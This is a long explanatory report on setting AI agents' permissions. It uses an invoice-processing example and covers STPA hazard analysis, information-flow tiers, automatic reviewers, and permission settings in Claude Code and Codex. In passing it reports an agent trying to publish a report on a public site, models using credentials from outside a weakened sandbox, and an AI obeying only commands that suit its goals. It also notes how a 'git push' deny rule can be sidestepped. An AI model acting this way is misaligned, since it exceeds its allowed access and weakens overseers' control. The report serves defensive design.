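| Wrong duration | Doesn't apply, because saving a record has no duration | None |

The hold on payments does have a duration. Under the hierarchy, the agent already holds a supplier's payments while a change of bank details is open, as a safeguard against theft. If the agent releases them too soon, the money may go to a closed account. If it holds them too long, the supplier goes unpaid, and anyone who can email the company can cause this by repeatedly asking for a change. The company could require the clerk to confirm or cancel each request within two working days, and to call the supplier if the requests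 keep coming.

The constraint in the second row also does more than negate the unsafe case. Negation alone would give "the agent must not enter an account that the supplier doesn't control", which is correct but useless to an agent, because neither it nor the clerk can observe who controls an account. The telephone call is a way to find out, although it can fail.

Loss scenarios cover such failures. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts these scenarios into four classes by where the problem occurs. Each row below shows how a wrong account could get into the record.

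| Where the trouble lies | Example | Further constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The contact denies asking for a change, but the agent follows the email | The database must refuse a change without the clerk's recorded confirmation |
| Feedback | The clerk calls a number that a thief supplied | The clerk must see where the number came from and when it last changed |
| Control path | The agent sends nothing, but an accountant's spreadsheet import overwrites the account | The same check must apply to every route into the record |
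| Controlled process | Nobody sends a command, but the database merges two records for one supplier and keeps the wrong account | A merge must not alter bank details without a call |

The feedback row shows that a seemingly harmless action can have serious consequences. The hierarchy requires a call before anyone changes a supplier's telephone number in the record. But if the agent may also write notes about suppliers, it could copy a number from an email signature into a note, and a clerk in a hurry could dial it. The rule would not apply, because nobody would have changed the number in the record.

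The last two rows concern changes that the agent has no part in, so no limit on its authority would prevent them.

### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents. In its example, an agent resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list calendar events, update an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent moves it and sends the colleagues concerned an email that discloses the appointment.

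There is no attacker in this example, and each tool correctly executed the agent's commands. The user had approved moving the meeting, but that approval gate did not prevent the harm because the harm came from the email that followed.

To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues begin with everyone the agent affects and ask what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The people invited to the meeting value timely news, so a delay in hearing about a change is a loss too. The developer then works out which behaviour could cause each loss and decides which losses are important enough to address. This produces two requirements:

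- Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has authorised it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells everyone else who is attending.

A language model will probably follow these instructions most of the time. To guarantee that it does, the developer has to turn them into specifications that ordinary software can check. The first becomes a rule about where information may flow. All details of an event are private from people who aren't attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The second becomes a rule about order, which requires one email to every attendee directly after each update.

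The first specification is stricter than the requirement, which makes it easier to enforce. Software enforcing the specification only has to check whether the colleagues were invited, whereas software that looks for sensitive emails has to identify an appointment as medical, which may not be obvious from its title.

### Labels and the four tiers

To apply the rule about information, the software needs a record of which data are private and which tools send data outside. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that makes such descriptions optional. Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels compulsory: what a tool can do (for example, only read, or also write), how confidential its data are, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. If a tool labels an event title as private, the software can stop the title from going to any tool that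 writes to the outside world. If the tool labels the title as possibly containing personal information, the software can ask the user.

Software outside the agent intercepts each tool call before it runs and puts it in one of four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Example from the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | Insists that the action takes place | After each update, every attendee gets an email |
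| Allow | Lets the action through without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
| Confirm | Asks the user | Whether an email should include private information |

The second tier is easy to overlook because people usually think of an agent's limits as things it must not do. An agent that moves a meeting without telling anyone has not taken any prohibited action. STPA prompts the developer to look for such omissions, because the first of its four types of unsafe control action is a command that a controller fails to give.

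Developers can choose how cautious to be. Doshi and colleagues suggest one policy that blocks all emails once the agent has listed the events. That would prevent the leak, but an agent that must list the events to find a conflict could then never send the notifications that the second specification requires. A more flexible policy hides unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, or permits emails that follow an approved template. The developer could also require confirmation only for emails that leave the company. Confirming only doubtful or high-stakes cases should reduce approval fatigue, though Doshi and colleagues have not yet measured this.

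They tested the idea with a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. This is strong evidence that the rules are consistent and work as intended within the model, but much weaker evidence about a working agent, because the researchers haven't yet built the software that would intercept the tool calls.

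The result also depends on correct labels. If someone's calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the software will let it through. Tracking derived information is harder still. Everything an agent has read can influence what it writes next, so a strict tracker would treat every later email as private, and a lenient one might miss a paraphrase. Even Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which only had to track the contents of files, missed some violations.

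The calendar agent has only three tools and one purpose. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they think it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for one that can do anything. They also accept that some high-stakes work may call for very little autonomy, or for no agent at all.

### The effort involved

Even a small system can require a lot of analysis. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in all four ways, there are 80 unsafe control actions. With four kinds of scenario for each, there are 320 scenarios, which would take about 53 hours to analyze at ten minutes each. The actual numbers may be higher or lower, because some ways don't apply and others apply in several contexts.

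Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, say many comparisons have found that it identifies every scenario found by older methods, plus others that they miss, and costs much less. Independent evidence would be more convincing, but the claim is plausible for software, where many accidents involve no broken part.

An analysis done this way can still be incomplete. The four categories may cover every way a command can be unsafe, but the analyst has to think of the commands and the contexts. Thomas reports that every time anyone has tried his four classes of scenario, they have turned up cases that earlier analysts overlooked. This favours the newer procedure, and it also shows that the older searches had gaps. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to AI systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, and say they know of no hazard analysis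 technique that can guarantee finding every hazard.

### Language models as analysts

Much of the work consists of asking the same questions about one command after another, which suits a language model. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Working through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They say they wouldn't otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

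A person then had to supervise the model as it merged the 1,159 hazards into 50, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. The model generated hazards easily, but people still had to decide which ones mattered, and the researchers designed safeguards for only three.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as both correct and useful. In two earlier tests the researchers cite, about half the output or less was correct.

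The 98% is too high. The researchers copied the lists from a handbook chapter that uses several examples, so the lists included hazards from other systems. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned those hazards, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, though they seem of little use to someone designing aircraft brakes. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, but a more basic limitation is that the test measured how much of the output was good, not how many important scenarios were missing.

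Models can still catch things that experts miss. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses, it linked a non-patient's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient. The handbook omits that link.

### Analysing the analysis tool

A tool that drafts safety analyses can do harm, for instance by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and then applied STPA to it in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The analysis found hazards such as an unrecorded call to the model, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a tampered description of the system that steers the results. The researchers wrote rules into the code to address these hazards. For example,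 the tool won't produce a PDF or an email while its checks find errors, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

Unlike a plain prompt, the tool also prevents the model from skipping a category by accident. For every control action, ordinary code creates four slots, and the model has to fill each one with an unsafe case or a reason why none applies. But the model also writes the list of control actions, so the code creates no slots for an action that the model forgets. The five models tested on three ordinary systems, including an infusion pump, identified on average between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A company that used the least thorough model would still get a fully completed table.

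Tetteh and colleagues also report an exploratory result that didn't hold up. The tool had seemed to need the fullest set of instructions to find all eight of its own governance rules. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, it found three of the eight with those instructions and six with no instructions. Two stronger models found all eight, but the researchers counted a rule as found if certain keywords appeared in the text, which is a crude test of understanding.

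### A stop command that comes too late

Researchers have also used STPA to study *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a coding agent working inside an AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In their control structure, a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code.

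In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent after it has produced something harmful. The team may have correctly decided to stop it but had to wait for an internal procedure, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Neither scenario requires a faulty model or a careless person. Barrett and colleagues also expect timing to be especially difficult when the controller is a person and the system acts much faster. They add that a command can arrive on time but have no effect, because the AI system obeys only commands that don't interfere with its own goals.

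The invoice company has the same timing problem on a smaller scale. If the clerk reads the agent's log at five o'clock and the payment software sends orders every hour, a command to stop will come too late for most of the day's payments. More alerts wouldn't help a clerk who is out of the office. The company could instead make the payment software wait one working day before paying any account that has recently changed.

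Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to examine published safety frameworks. They found a named role that could expand an AI system's deployment, but none that could reduce it. In the invoice company's control structure, only the finance director sets the agent's access. If the agent starts making bad changes while the director is on holiday, the clerk can pause it, but nobody can reduce its access before it restarts.

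These studies are more useful for identifying possible problems than for showing how common they are. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, used a language model to draft the scenarios, and describe the results as candidates. They also note that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure from the same documents, just as different people write different task hierarchies.

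### Limits on combinations, without probabilities

STPA's main advantage over the other methods is that it can limit combinations of actions that are harmless individually. Under the p × c rule, saving a telephone number in a note has a negligible expected loss, and a Fitts list would assign it to the agent. In STPA, earlier actions can be part of the context that makes a command unsafe, so a constraint can cover the whole sequence. One such constraint is that the clerk must never confirm bank details by calling a number that came from a note.

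Hierarchical task analysis can find some of these cases too. It found the one in which a thief first changes the telephone number in the record, but only because someone asked the right question about the plan. In STPA, analysts ask that question routinely because they work back from the hazard. This is also the only practical way to search, since 20 control actions make 380 ordered pairs and nobody is likely to go through them all.

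The method doesn't supply probabilities. Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength, because they don't think software and people fail at random the way worn parts do. They cite an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, whose maker calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

But a company with 320 scenarios and no probabilities can't easily tell which ones to spend money on. It can rank them by the seriousness of the loss each could cause. A database merge that overwrites an account would then rank as high as a false email, though the merge may happen once in ten years and the emails every week. Carlucci and colleagues leave such ranking to organisations that have records of their own incidents. The invoice company could enforce the constraints against ruinous losses at any reasonable cost, and use expected loss to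 decide which of the others are worth having.

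## Turning the analyses into permissions for an agent

The invoice company now has most of what it needs to set the agent's authority. The hierarchy lists the operations and the evidence for each goal, tests give the error rates, interdependence analysis shows what people must see or contribute, and system-theoretic process analysis supplies the constraints. No established standard combines these outputs, so the procedure below is pieced together from these methods. Nobody has tested whether it prevents more losses than a sensible manager would.

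The company gives each leaf operation one of four permissions: *act alone*, *act and report*, *ask first* or *never*. It applies four rules in order:

1. If a constraint reserves the operation for a person, the agent never does it.
2. If an error could ruin the company, the agent asks first, unless a hard limit keeps the loss small.
3. If a review would prevent more loss than it costs, the agent asks first.
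4. Otherwise the agent acts. It also reports if someone needs the information or if small errors could add up unnoticed.

The error rates and losses in the table are invented, and a review costs $4, as before.

| Leaf operation | Evidence for the goal | Error rate | Expected loss per case | What people see or supply | Constraint | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 New invoice or not | No earlier invoice has this supplier and number | 0.1% | $0.40 | Clerk settles possible duplicates | No payment while in doubt | Act alone |
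| 1.2 Data on file | Order number exists, total is plausible | 2% | $0.10 | Clerk checks the first invoice in a new layout | Text on an invoice is never an instruction | Act alone; ask first for a new layout |
| 1.3 Lines add up | Sum equals total | Near 0 | Near $0 | Nothing | Ordinary software does the sum | Act alone |
| 2.1 Right order open | Supplier and order number agree | 0.5% | $0.10 | Nothing | Agent can't edit orders | Act alone |
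| 2.2 Quantity differences on file | Every line has a match or a recorded difference | 0.5% | $0.20 | Nothing | Agent can't edit orders | Act alone |
| 2.3 Price differences on file | Every price has a match or a recorded difference | 0.5% | $0.20 | Nothing | Agent can't edit orders | Act alone |
| 3.1 Cause of mismatch clear | A document that names this product | 5% | $3.00 | Clerk can open that document | Clerk decides above $200 | Act and report; ask first above $200 |
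| 3.2 Supplier has a proposal | Contact on file acknowledges it | 1% | $1.00 | Clerk's notes on the supplier | No offer above $200 | Act and report |
| 3.3 Supplier has answered | Reply from the contact on file | 1% | $0.10 | Nothing | A queue reopens the case after five working days | Act alone |
| 3.4 Correction on file | Second comparison finds no difference | 1% | $0.60 | Buyer makes any change to the order | Agent can't edit orders | Act and report |
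| 4.1 Change confirmed by telephone | Clerk's record of the call | Not tested | None set | Clerk calls, and sees when the number last changed | Number must predate the request | Never |
| 4.2 Contact details current | Supplier confirms them | 0.5% | $0.05 for an address | Clerk sees every change | New telephone number needs 4.1 | Act and report; ask first for a telephone number |
| 4.3 Bank details current | Clerk's typed number equals the agent's | 0.5% | $100 | Clerk types the number from the call | Database requires 4.1 | Ask first |
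| 5.1 Amount correct | Software finds the amounts equal | Near 0 | Near $0 | Nothing | Fixed check | Act alone |
| 5.2 Account correct | Software finds the accounts equal | Near 0 | Near $0 | Nothing | Uses the record, never the invoice | Act alone |
| 5.3 Date correct | Date meets the terms on file | 0.5% | $0.05 | Finance director sets the terms | No date before the goods are due | Act alone |
| 5.4 Bank has the order | Pending payment shows amount, account and date | 0.1% | $2.00 | Clerk gets a daily list | One-day wait and $500 cap for a changed account | Act and report |

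The agent makes the most errors in 3.1, but it can work there without asking because the $200 limit keeps the losses small. It gets only one in 200 bank details wrong, but it has to ask every time.

### Errors across many operations

The whole job can have an unacceptable error rate even when each row looks acceptable. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An invoice that matches its order goes through ten of the leaf operations. At the rates in the table, about 4% of such invoices would have an error, twice the rate for the least reliable of those ten operations.

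Checks can recover much of this. If a check after each step catches and corrects a share d of the errors, the probability that n steps all end up right is

(1 − p·(1 − d))ⁿ

With 20 steps and p = 0.01, that comes to 96% if d is 0.8, but only 84% if d is 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. A single check at the end that catches 80% of faulty results would also give about 96%, with one review instead of 20. That 80% may be optimistic, though, because the reviewer has to find one mistake among 20 steps. A final check also comes too late for any error that has already had an effect, so the company needs a check just before each step it can't undo.

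Errors are seldom independent. If each step has a 1% error rate, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error could be as low as 80%, if no two errors occur in the same run, or as high as 99%, if they always occur together. Correlation can produce more clean runs, but the bad runs then contain many errors, and a check may fail for the same reason the steps did. An agent that misunderstands a supplier's layout will probably misunderstand it again when it rereads the invoice, so d for that error is close to zero. Comparing the invoice with the order works better because the order comes from a different source.

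One error can also cause the next. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, found that agents often wrongly assumed their previous actions had succeeded. An agent that opens the wrong order may then do every later step correctly on the wrong document. Tests of single operations with clean inputs miss such failures, so the company should also test the agent on whole invoices, from arrival to payment.

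### Permitted steps that combine into a loss

Suppose the company had let the agent edit orders. A supplier invoices $2,150 for a $2,000 order. The agent raises the order to $2,150, compares it with the invoice again and finds no difference. Every operation has its evidence, but the company has overpaid by $150. Accountants prevent this by separating duties, so that nobody can both settle a dispute and change the record that would expose a bad settlement. The table follows the same principle by leaving changes to orders with the buyer.

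The company would not find this case by reading down the permission column, so it has to work back from each hazard, as in system-theoretic process analysis. Some permissions will then depend on what happened earlier or could happen later, which is why the table gives no expected loss for a new telephone number.

Usage data don't help much in estimating how common harmful combinations are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible. This is reassuring about single actions, although privacy limits prevented anyone from checking the classifications by hand. But Anthropic could only analyse each call in isolation and couldn't reconstruct the sequences. If an agent edited the order and then paid the invoice, such data would show two ordinary calls.

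### Permissions for steps, tools or outcomes

The agent may also take steps that nobody analysed. Xu and colleagues count replanning among an agent's core capabilities, because in much delegated work the agent discovers the relevant files, rules and obstacles only as it works. Users usually want the agent to replan, but in one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it and prompted the user to decide how to proceed. A table of analysed steps might well have included the upload, but few people would have thought to include publishing on a public site.

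| Permission attached to | Example | If the agent changes its plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step | May send the proposal in 3.2 | The new step has no permission | Work keeps stopping, so people loosen the rule |
| A tool | May use email | The permission still applies | It covers harmful and harmless uses alike |
| An outcome | No new bank account without a recorded call | The limit applies by any route | Something has to recognise the outcome |

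Tool permissions are easy to set but can leave gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, doesn't match the same command with an option inserted before "push". The documentation warns that such rules cover the form Claude usually writes and are not a security boundary. A rule that removes the whole command-line tool is much harder to get around, but it also blocks useful commands.

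In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and judges them mostly by their outcomes. According to Anthropic, it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, for example, and code changes that would leak a secret once someone ran them. The second model has to predict what an action will do, so it makes mistakes. OpenAI's counterpart has the same limitation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped, for instance by weakening security settings.

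The invoice company can avoid most of this guesswork because its worst outcomes can occur in only a few places. Whatever the agent was planning, the supplier database can reject a new account unless there is a record of the call, and the payment software can apply the one-day wait and the cap. Tool permissions can then set an outer limit by letting the agent's login read orders but not change them, and by blocking access to public websites. Promises in emails are harder to control, since an agent could offer a supplier a permanent price rise without touching any record. For these, the company has to rely on a second model or a clerk reading a sample of the emails.

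### When permissions expire

The error rates in the table apply to one model with one set of tools. Anthropic reported tests in November 2026 in which models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. A company that tested one version and then ran the other would have misjudged this risk by a factor of more than 12.

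This improvement doesn't justify widening permissions with every upgrade, because the next model may be worse at something the company cares about. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Because the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox, neither percentage is an estimate of how often these models stray in ordinary work.

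The company would also need two and a half years to test the agent on real bank changes, and new models come out much more often than that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, less than four months after an outside firm tested Fable 5 as a current model. The company will therefore depend heavily on limits that hold whatever the model does.

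Product updates can change permissions too. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan unless someone has set another mode. A company that relied on the old default could have replaced its employees' approvals with an automatic check just by installing the update. Access also tends to grow as people get used to it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company would have refused outright a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access was routine by May 2026.

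Approvals last for very different periods. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but Anthropic's documentation says that "don't ask again" for a shell command creates a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. Limits that a user states in conversation, such as telling Claude not to deploy anything until they have reviewed it, can be lost before the user intends. Auto mode enforces these limits by rereading the conversation, and they can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

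The company could decide in advance which changes require a new analysis:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model | Error rates, tests on whole invoices, and tests of whether the agent respects its limits |
| New tool or wider access | Interdependence ratings, control structure and unsafe control actions |
| Change to the job or its goals | The affected branch of the hierarchy, then its rows in the table |
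| Update to the agent product | A comparison of the actual settings with the table |
| Loss or near miss | The rows involved, and combinations that include them |
| Expiry date | A check of a random sample of recent cases |

Each permission to act could have an expiry date, perhaps six months ahead, after which the agent has to ask. The dates should be staggered, because if every permission lapsed on the same day, the clerk would face thousands of requests and approve them without reading them. Prohibitions shouldn't lapse. If nobody reviews the table, the agent should end up with less authority than before.

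Good logs make all of this much cheaper. OpenAI (2026) describes logs for its coding agent, Codex, that include users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. Its security staff use them to work out why an agent did something unusual, which ordinary security logs don't explain. For the invoice agent, the company would also want to record:

- the model version, the settings and the version of the permission table in force;
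- the operation, and the evidence that its goal was attained;
- what the reviewer saw, what they decided and how long they took;
- each blocked action and what the agent tried next;
- errors that came to light later, linked to the original case.

Supplier and invoice numbers on every log entry would let someone connect a new telephone number with a change of bank details three weeks later. The log should also include uneventful cases, since the company can't calculate an error rate from the errors alone. Software outside the agent should write the log. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, blocks Claude from writing to the records of its own sessions.

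### Permission settings in Claude Code and Codex

The two best-documented coding agents offer settings close to the four permissions, though neither company expects users to do a task analysis first.

| Permission | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Allow rule, or approval by the automatic check | Routine action inside the sandbox |
| Act and report | File edits that the user reviews afterwards | Activity logs |
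| Ask first | Ask rule | Request to go beyond the sandbox |
| Never | Deny rule | Rule that forbids a command |

In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides an ask rule, which overrides an allow rule, however specific each one is. The company could therefore let the agent act alone but require it to ask about new layouts, if the software could tell which layouts were new. It couldn't make exceptions to a deny rule.

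Codex's permissions depend more on where the agent acts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox determines which files and networks the agent can reach, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: one only reads, one can also write in the project's folders, and one has no sandbox restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and got no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

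This works well for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file in the project folder. But in the invoice job, the most dangerous action takes place inside the supplier database, where the agent does its ordinary work. So a boundary around the database would let a change of bank details through without review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

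Users may not keep the limits they are given. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff allowing every command that began with "python".

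People also give agents wider permissions as they gain experience. In the February usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, but an interruption helps only if the person notices the problem before the action takes effect. Someone watching an agent rewrite a file has a good chance of noticing in time, but an accounts clerk who reads a payment list at the end of the day does not.

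These settings reflect trust in the agent and impatience with it more than any estimate of the harm a particular action could do. That is understandable in a general product, because its makers can't know which fields in a customer's database are dangerous. The invoice company does know, so it has less justification for choosing one mode for the whole job.

### Automation levels in OS-MAP

A single level for a whole task has the same drawback. OS-MAP, published in July 2025, sorts 416 computer tasks by how much the agent must do without help. The table gives the highest success rate any agent achieved at each level.

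| Level | What the agent does | Tasks | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Carries out single commands | 25 | 48.0% | 96.0% |
| L2 | Plans its own steps in predictable conditions | 234 | 15.1% | 74.8% |
| L3 | Adapts when conditions change | 115 | 2.7% | 65.2% |
| L4 | Coordinates work across applications | 42 | 2.4% | 59.5% |
| L5 | Anticipates needs and acts unprompted | 0 | None | None |

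Later models have surpassed these scores. The benchmark includes 255 tasks from OSWorld, on which GPT-6 Astra now beats the human reference score. The levels still describe reasonably well how work can shift from a person to an agent, and they show that "automation" can mean anything from clicking a named button to running a whole workflow.

The task levels don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. In one L2 task, an agent was supposed to delete only the YouTube entries from a browser's history, but it deleted the entire history. In the invoice job, changing a bank account is at most an L2 task because it takes a few predictable steps, while settling a dispute across email, orders and invoices is closer to L4. A company that granted authority by level would let the agent change bank accounts long before it let the agent settle a dispute by offering a supplier a $20 credit.

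Chen and colleagues included an action that lets the agent hand control to a simulated person, for example to log in. But to keep the tests repeatable, they left out tasks that depend on real accounts or have effects outside the test machine. The tests therefore cover almost none of the operations for which the invoice agent has to ask permission.
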